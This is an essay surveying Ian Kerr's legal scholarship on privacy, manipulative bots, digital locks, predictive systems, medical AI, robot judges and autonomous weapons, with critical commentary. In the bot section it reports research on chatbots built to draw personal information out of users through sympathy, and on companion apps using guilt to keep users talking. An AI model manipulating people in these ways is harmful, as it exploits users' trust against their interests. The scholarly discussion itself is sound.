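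Some of the evidence in the judgment supports Kerr. Justice Binnie cited a New South Wales review of 17 police dogs that had signalled drugs 10,211 times. Searches after a signal found drugs only 26 per cent of the time. He answered that suspicion must rest on facts a court can check, and that judges can look at each dog's record. He also justified the lower standard on the ground that a dog reveals nothing except drugs. Kerr expected electronic noses and AI to supplement the dogs, and worried about how closely the state could watch people if the same standard applied to these technologies. By Justice Binnie's reasoning, though, a system that records everything in a crowd should not qualify for the lower standard.

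In a 2012 chapter, excerpted in *Thursday Thinkpiece* (McGill and Kerr, 2013), Kerr and McGill objected to courts deciding what privacy people can expect by looking at what technology and the police already do. McLachlen goes further in *Reasonable Expectations Make Unreasonable Inferences*, arguing that the reasonable-expectation test itself has failed. Wherever a court finds no reasonable expectation of privacy, the state may collect what it likes, and cheap automated surveillance makes those areas far more revealing than before.

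### Bots that make friends

In "Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce" (2004), Kerr wrote about software that gets people to give out personal information gladly. Companies had begun to put chatty virtual representatives on their websites, and his examples included a flirtation with one called Nicole. People respond socially to things that talk to them, so they can come to trust a friendly-seeming bot in something like the way they trust friends. The company can then use that trust to sell products and collect personal details.

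Kate Darling, writing in the memorial symposium *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, stressed that Kerr thought existing law would miss manipulation by bots. A bot can manipulate customers without lying, so there may be no misrepresentation, and without applying the kind of pressure that the law calls undue influence. Because the customers have agreed to share their data, there may be no breach of privacy either. Kerr asked legislators to rethink consumer protection and to study automated manipulation.

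One could reply that charming salespeople have always done this and that adults know how to deal with them. A customer who knows that Nicole is a program may be more careful with it than with a person. In 2004 this was hard to settle because the bots were bad at conversation.

Better evidence now comes from *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 502 people. Chatbots instructed to draw out personal information in various ways obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective approach was a social one, in which the chatbot offered sympathy and shared stories without making people feel they were taking much of a risk. This is very close to what Kerr described, and it counts against the idea that people protect themselves when they know they are talking to a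 machine. Because the researchers built these chatbots to extract data, the trial shows what a company could do but not how many companies do it.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In roughly two out of five, the app responded with tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking for longer, but they also made some people angry and more inclined to leave the app. The study measured attention rather than disclosure, so it supports Kerr's warning less directly, but it does show companies using an imitation of friendship against their customers' stated wishes. Kerr expected the friendliness to help sell something else, and he seems not to have foreseen how many people would pay for the companionship itself.

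### Locks that prevent wrongdoing

In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindles. In a newspaper article about the deletion, Kerr recalled Justice Binnie's remark about the book and said he still hadn't worked out what the judge meant. The deletion interested him because Amazon did not have to sue anyone or ask for the books back.

Kerr wrote for years about digital locks, technical controls that prevent people from using a work or device in certain ways instead of punishing them afterwards. In 2004, he and Jane Bailey pointed out that a lock on a song or book often comes with a database of who uses the work. When the government proposed in 2005 to protect such locks by law, he complained that it had said "not one word" about privacy. Parliament protected them in 2012, with an exception for people who break a lock to protect their personal information.

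In "Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue" (2010), Kerr observed that a lock can permit as well as exclude, because whoever holds the key decides who may do what. He then imagined a world with locks everywhere. As a boy, he had driven go-karts at Disneyland that nobody could crash. As an adult, he had pushed a supermarket trolley that stopped working at the edge of the shop's property, so he carried what he could to his car, several hundred metres away. The trolley stopped for customers who meant to return it as well as for thieves.

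Kerr took from Aristotle the idea that people become good by doing good things, and learn from experience to judge what a situation requires. If a machine makes the wrong act impossible, he argued, doing the right one requires no judgement and deserves no credit. People who live entirely among such machines would get no practice. Kerr was reversing the question Plato raised with the ring of Gyges, whether people would be good if nobody could stop them, by asking whether they could be good if they had no alternative.

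The argument is less convincing when a lock protects other people. A device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car also denies him a chance to choose well, but hardly anyone would risk a pedestrian's life for his moral education. Aristotle's views also fit the argument poorly, because he thought that good laws train citizens by making them act rightly before they understand why. Kerr could answer that people can still disobey a law, and that he was attacking a universal strategy of locks, not every lock. That makes the argument more plausible but weaker, since people with some locks in their lives still have plenty of occasions to lie, cheat or be kind. His complaint about who controls the locks is stronger, because the supermarket decided where its trolleys would stop without a vote by any legislature.

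### Institutions that predict people

In "Prediction, Preemption, Presumption" (2013), Kerr considered systems that predict who is likely to act badly and stop those people in advance, whereas a lock stops everyone. He began with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said that lawyers should look at the law as would a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. On this view, law consists of predictions. Admirers of legal technology like to cite Holmes as a forerunner, but Kerr noticed that Holmes's predictions were meant to tell ordinary people what the state might do to them, whereas the newer systems make predictions about ordinary people for institutions to use.

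Kerr had already used the example of no-fly lists in his article on sniffer dogs. Officials put a traveller on the list because of what she might do, and she may never learn why. A criminal court, by contrast, must wait until a crime has happened, tell the accused the charge, and presume innocence until the prosecution proves its case. Kerr feared that if prediction came to seem easy and reliable, institutions would prefer to act early, and these protections would never apply.

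Courts made predictions long before computers, though, when they granted bail or parole, and the presumption of innocence applies to criminal trials, not to decisions about who may board a plane. If someone has to predict, a tested system may do less harm than a tired official acting on a hunch. Kerr replied that accuracy is not the only issue. He thought the presumption of innocence reflected a wider principle, that institutions should not assume certain things about people even when they are probably true. He did not say which things, and admitted that the chapter offered no concrete solutions. But he objected most to predictions made without the person's "involvement or participation", which suggests the modest remedy of telling people about the prediction and letting them contest it.

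### Can a machine without a mind invade privacy?

All these arguments depend on the idea that a machine can invade someone's privacy, which many lawyers doubted. If software reads a person's messages and no human sees them, it may seem that nobody has learned anything. Kerr answered these doubts in "Schrödinger's Robot" (2019), named after the physicist's thought experiment about a cat in a closed box. In Kerr's version, the box contains a robot that holds information about someone, and nobody outside knows what that information is.

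In his summary of the paper, Kerr accepts that today's machines are not conscious. He started from the view that a person loses privacy when somebody else comes to know things about them, and he thought a system can know things if it forms beliefs by a reliable method and can act on them in ways that affect people's lives. Suppose an insurer's software reads a customer's messages, correctly infers that she is ill, and raises her premium without any employee learning why. Kerr would say that she has lost privacy, because the software worked out something intimate about her and she is worse off as a result. Most people in her position would probably agree.

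A critic could say that the customer was treated unfairly, which is a different wrong from losing privacy. If the software had wrongly inferred that a healthy woman was ill and raised her premium, she would be just as badly off, yet on Kerr's account she would have lost no privacy through the inference, because it was false. Kerr could accept this, since a false rumour also harms people without revealing anything about them. A harder case is software that infers the illness correctly and then deletes the result. If the customer loses no privacy, then acting on the knowledge matters more than having it. Otherwise, many harmless programs, perhaps even spam filters, constantly invade privacy.

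The European Union's data protection law regulates the automated processing of personal data whether or not anyone reads the result. Kerr's account is more useful where the law still depends on whether somebody has learned something. In *A.M.* a police officer stood beside the dog and learned what it had found, but an automated system could sniff the bag and refuse the student entry to the school because of what it detected, without informing anyone.

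## When did he think decisions should be handed to machines?

In 2007 the South Korean government wanted a robot in every home by 2020, and planned to write ethical guidelines for robots' makers, their users and "the robots themselves". It hoped to create a world market for domestic robots, and it expected a shortage of workers because the country had the world's lowest birth rate. In *Minding The Machines*, an article for the *Ottawa Citizen*, Kerr (2007) wrote that before anyone drafted rules for robot nannies, people should ask whether a falling birth rate was a problem and whether robots were the right response to it. He also wondered how the guidelines would treat the machine-gun sentry robots that Samsung had built, with government money, to guard the northern border.

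Kerr called himself a "reluctant optimist" about automation, so he was open to handing some decisions to machines. Over the next twelve years, he and his co-authors tried to work out when machines should diagnose illness, judge cases or kill in war.

### Robots as experts

When IBM's question-answering program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Kerr wrote in a newspaper that it created only the illusion of intelligence. But he and Millar later argued in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, a chapter of *Robot Law*, that programs like Watson are better seen as experts than as tools.

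A robot that paints cars should be predictable, but Watson's programmers can read every line of its code and still not know what it will answer, because it searches a vast and changing body of text and is trained by people who mark its answers right or wrong. Millar and Kerr compared this with the sociologist Harry Collins's finding that laboratory scientists often cannot repeat an experiment from the published method and have to learn it beside someone who has done it. In doing so they pick up tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules. Watson's code does not fully explain its success either, and Millar and Kerr took this as a weak form of tacit knowledge, without claiming that Watson understood anything.

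Millar and Kerr counted a robot as an expert if there was strong evidence that it consistently performed a well-defined set of expert tasks, with better results on average than the average human expert. Their definition doesn't mention tacit knowledge. There would be as much reason to follow a simple formula that beat doctors at predicting heart attacks, although nobody would call it an expert. The label therefore matters less than they suggested when a hospital is deciding whether to rely on a machine. It matters more when a court has to decide who is responsible for a mistake.

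Millar and Kerr based their case for delegation, which means handing a human's task or decision to a machine, on evidence-based medicine. If the best evidence favours one treatment, a doctor should use it. They called this the "normative pull" of evidence and thought it applied equally to the choice of whether a human or a machine makes the diagnosis. A hospital that keeps humans in charge of a task that machines do better accepts worse results for its patients.

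Millar and Kerr tested this on four cases in which a human expert, such as a doctor, and an expert robot must decide quickly. If both are right, or both are wrong, there is little to argue about. If the robot is right and the doctor overrules it, the patient suffers and the doctor has no good answer when she asks why he ignored the better performer. The hard case is when the robot is wrong and the doctor is right. Millar and Kerr thought the doctor should have deferred even then, because beforehand this case looks exactly like the previous one, and a doctor who saves the patient by overruling the robot has been lucky.

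Suppose, using figures they mentioned in passing, that the robot is right nine times in ten and the doctor seven. In a hundred cases, the robot will be right and the doctor wrong at least 20 times, and the reverse will happen at most 10 times. Someone with no other information should therefore choose the robot. But doctors know things about their patients, such as that one has just returned from a malarial region, and if the program lacks that information, its overall record is poor evidence about that patient.

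Millar and Kerr replied that in most disagreements each expert thinks the evidence is clearly on their side, and in an emergency nobody has time to find out who is right. That is true, but a hospital could check afterwards how often its doctors' overrides helped. If the overrides usually helped, evidence-based practice would favour allowing them. The chapter's conclusion depends on the result of such a check, which Millar and Kerr did not have.

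### When the machine cannot explain itself

If a human doctor misses a diagnosis, a court asks whether he met the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that negligence law requires. Other doctors testify about how he reached his conclusion and whether it was sound. Millar and Kerr saw that this would be difficult with an expert robot, because perhaps nobody could say how it had reached its answer. Product liability would not fit well either, since the robot might not have malfunctioned. Nor had it exceeded its instructions, as the purchasing software in Kerr's work on contracts had. The hospital could point only to the robot's track record. Millar and Kerr called this a paradox, because respect for evidence leads the hospital to use a robot whose particular decisions it has no evidence to explain.

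The paradox is weaker than it looks. Millar and Kerr's own example of an evidence-based choice was acetaminophen for a high fever. Scientists still do not fully understand how the drug works, yet courts can judge a doctor's decision to prescribe it. They could also ask whether a hospital had tested its diagnostic system on similar patients and whether it had ignored warnings about errors. A patient would still lack an explanation of her own case, which may matter to her for reasons unrelated to compensation. Millar and Kerr decided against requiring robots to explain themselves because such a rule might block systems that would do a great deal of good.

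### How better diagnosis could make medicine worse

Kerr was more worried three years later. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau accepted that machines would become better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis and asked what would follow over decades. They thought medical malpractice law would push hospitals to depend too heavily on the machines.

The process would start with the standard of care. An early MRI scanner cost about $2 million, plus another million to install, yet failing to use one is now malpractice in many cases. Once a diagnostic system is demonstrably better than doctors, a hospital that doesn't use it will also risk being negligent. At first, hospitals will pay for both the system and the doctors who check it. Then they will save money by giving each remaining doctor more cases to check, until the checking becomes superficial. Doctors take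 a serious legal risk if they overrule the system, and may still be blamed if they miss its errors.

Students will notice and choose other specialties. The article quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's advice that medical schools "should stop training radiologists now". Its authors thought this extreme and cited American figures showing that applications to radiology had risen.

The shortage of specialists would then affect the machines. When someone invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can easily recognise a tumour on the new images, but the programs of 2019 needed thousands of new examples, each with a human expert's diagnosis attached. If few such experts remain, nobody can supply them. The situation is worse if machines also choose the treatment. If a system always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer, no new results will show that radiation works better, and neither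 the system nor its owners may detect the mistake. Froomkin and colleagues said that nobody could be confident accuracy would stay high or keep improving, though they did not predict that it would inevitably fall.

In a comment, Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation, objected that doctors would still judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. This is right for many false alarms, since a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour has corrected the machine. But a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years, and some are never found. The objection is stronger against the claim about diagnosis than against the one about treatment. Even for treatment, though, medicine can use the familiar method of running trials that compare the machine's preferred treatment with another.

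### Keeping the doctor involved

The article considered several remedies, including a tax on diagnostic AI to pay for a reserve corps of radiologists. It ultimately proposed changing the standard of care to always require both a machine and meaningful review by a doctor, leaving courts to decide what "meaningful" means. It acknowledged that paying for both would be expensive, that some patients might go without care as a result, and that the rule would not last for ever.

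Their own analysis raises another difficulty. The machine learns something from a doctor's override only when the doctor was right. This happens less often as the machine improves, so the remedy produces the least new knowledge when the danger of relying on machines is greatest.

Machines are now much closer to the superiority that the article assumed. According to CAFE, a legal news site, Microsoft tested an AI system on 56 of the most difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it got 80 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the gap in a hospital would probably be smaller. CAFE also reports an American Medical Association survey in which 66 per cent of doctors said they used AI.

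A doctor's review may add little to a machine's diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors and let half of them use a chatbot. Doctors with the chatbot scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while the chatbot alone did better than either group. A law that required doctors and chatbots to work together in this way could make diagnoses worse for today's patients in order to protect future ones.

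The fear about lost skills has better support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. But these doctors had held the instrument and made the decisions throughout. If using AI weakened their skills anyway, a rule that a doctor must take part will not preserve those skills. Froomkin and colleagues would have needed to ask for more, for instance that doctors do some of their work unaided, or write down a diagnosis before seeing the machine's.

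The legal pressure may also build more slowly than they expected. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better statistics alone should not oblige a doctor to follow a machine. She thinks the duty arises only when the doctor's institution has approved the system and the doctor can learn enough about it to make an informed judgement. If courts agree, hospitals will have more control over when the process begins, though they will still want to save money.

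### Why a robot should not be a judge

In medicine, Kerr wanted people to stay involved mainly because of the consequences if they did not. His objection to machine judges was more basic. *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (Kerr and Mathen, 2014), which he wrote for We Robot with his Ottawa colleague Carissima Mathen, opens with a story in which a terrorist attack badly injures the Chief Justice of the United States and surgeons discover that he is a machine. Its makers had programmed it to believe it was human, and nobody on the court had suspected anything. Kerr and Mathen asked whether it had ever really been a judge.

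Kerr and Mathen thought a robot was not fit to be a judge, for three reasons. A judge must swear an oath, and a robot with a false belief about what it is cannot form the moral intention that makes an oath binding. A judge must also follow rules, not just behave in line with them. For this point they drew on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished people who accept a rule as a reason for acting from observers who only predict what others will do. Finally, a judge has to justify decisions to the people they affect, and Kerr and Mathen doubted that anyone outside a community could do this for its members. In the memorial symposium, the law professor Kate Klonick quoted them as aiming for a "reductio ad absurdum" of projects to replace human judges (Jotwell's *Ian Kerr*).

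The story can just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Lawyers had read the robot's opinions for years, argued about them and relied on them. If the reasons in those opinions were good, the discovery does not obviously make them bad. Kerr and Mathen could say that the robot had never accepted the law as binding, but a human judge who privately regards the law as a game may not accept it either, and his rulings stand. The argument about the oath is even narrower, because it depends on the robot's false belief about itself and would not apply to a machine that knew what it was.

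In a later interview for Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, Kerr said that machines can learn from old cases what the law is, but not what it ought to be, so a machine judge might apply existing law perfectly without improving it. Many disputes can be settled without improving the law. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, cites the argument that a quicker, cheaper and more mechanical process would suit a large number of them. Someone who has waited two years to recover a deposit may value a correct answer from a machine more than the chance to discuss justice with other people.

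His worry about old cases applies more strongly where human judges remain. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Regulate AI* (2023) describes Chinese software that gives judges an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed decision differs too much from past ones. A court in Suzhou has tried a system that drafts the grounds of decision and the sentence with one click. A human judge still signs the judgment, but may stop departing from past decisions to avoid the warning.

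There is also good reason to treat judges differently from radiologists. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right, but many legal decisions cannot be tested in a similar way because people disagree about what the right result would have been. A machine judge therefore could not build up the kind of record on which Millar and Kerr's argument depends. And the losing side is entitled to reasons as well as a result.

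### How new weapons change what seems necessary

Kerr most firmly opposed handing decisions to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. International humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and use force only when militarily necessary. Debate about these weapons usually concerns whether they could comply with such rules. In *Asleep at the Switch?*, Kerr and Szilagyi (2016) argued that the weapons would also change how the rules apply.

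What an army regards as necessary depends partly on what it can do. Suppose a commander wants to clear a village of enemy fighters but decides to go around it because she would lose forty soldiers. If she later receives robots that can do the job with no losses, clearing the village becomes an option, then the obvious plan, and before long it seems necessary. The rule about necessity has not changed, but it now permits an attack that would not have happened without the robots. Kerr and Szilagyi therefore called such weapons a "force multiplier" of military necessity. They concluded that lawyers should not treat the law as neutral between technologies.

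A better weapon can also tighten the rules. An army must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and more precise weapons make more precautions feasible. Bombing a whole street is harder to defend if a small drone could have hit one room. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument still holds, because the number of attacks may grow even as each one harms fewer civilians. Whether total harm rises or falls would then depend on how much more often armies fight.

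In a companion article, *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?*, Kerr and Szilagyi called this effect a "normative pull". Kerr had used the same phrase with Millar to mean a good reason to trust machines, but here it was a warning that people mistake what a machine makes possible for what they ought to do.

### The campaign for a ban

Kerr also took the argument to the public in "Keep Killer Robots Fictional", an *Ottawa Citizen* article about supporters of robotic warfare who wanted to move from drones to fully autonomous weapons. In July 2015 he signed an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and he explained his reasons in the same newspaper. The University of Ottawa credits him with leading a later effort in which hundreds of Canadian AI researchers wrote to their government asking it to support an international ban.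 He also made the case to member states at the United Nations.

Kerr did not live to see much progress toward a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, and *Handle With Care* (2022) found that there was still no ban nine years later. In March 2020, seven months after Kerr's death, Libyan forces used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones to hunt militia members, in what The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) calls the first known operation of its kind.

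The Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva, is one of the main forums for international talks on these weapons. According to *Handle With Care*, the treaty's then most recent review conference had failed to reach consensus even on whether new international laws were needed.

### Why trust the machine that diagnoses but not the one that kills?

Kerr's two chapters in *Robot Law*, one with Millar and one with Szilagyi, may seem to contradict each other. With Millar he argued that a doctor should give way to a machine that gets better results. In the 2015 article he said that no results could justify letting a machine decide whom to kill. According to his own summary, handing over such decisions crosses "a fundamental moral line", and "playing Russian roulette with the lives of others" can never be right merely because it works.

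The obvious reply is that a more accurate weapon might spare civilians. Soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful, and they kill people by mistake. If a machine killed half as many civilians in the same battle, banning it would double the civilian deaths. Heller (2023) argues against rejecting autonomous weapons for not being human, and civilians under fire might well agree. Kerr's comparison with Russian roulette does not answer this point, because refusing to play roulette puts nobody at risk, while refusing to use the machine often leaves the fighting to young soldiers.

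Kerr could point out that a patient usually agrees to treatment and that the machine is there for her benefit, whereas nobody agrees to be a target. This explains why killing needs a stronger justification than diagnosis, but not why a human must provide it, since a soldier's target hasn't agreed either. His argument about judges is more useful here. If a decision to kill, like a judgment, has to come from someone who can give reasons for it and answer for it, a machine's accuracy is irrelevant.

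That position means accepting some avoidable deaths so that a person remains answerable for the others. It also requires the person to be really in charge. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) argues that armies now keep just enough nominal human control to deflect responsibility while software shapes the decisions. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes is in much the same situation as the overloaded radiologist in the 2019 article.

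Kerr could have made a less absolute argument, which may be better. He and Millar asked for strong evidence that a machine outperforms people at a well-defined task before people defer to it. Telling a fighter from a farmer in an unfamiliar town is not well defined, and armies have no equivalent of a biopsy for checking afterwards how often they were right. By that test, nobody should yet defer to an autonomous weapon. Even with good evidence, the point about military necessity would still apply, because if a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but its owner attacks twice as often, just as many civilians die.
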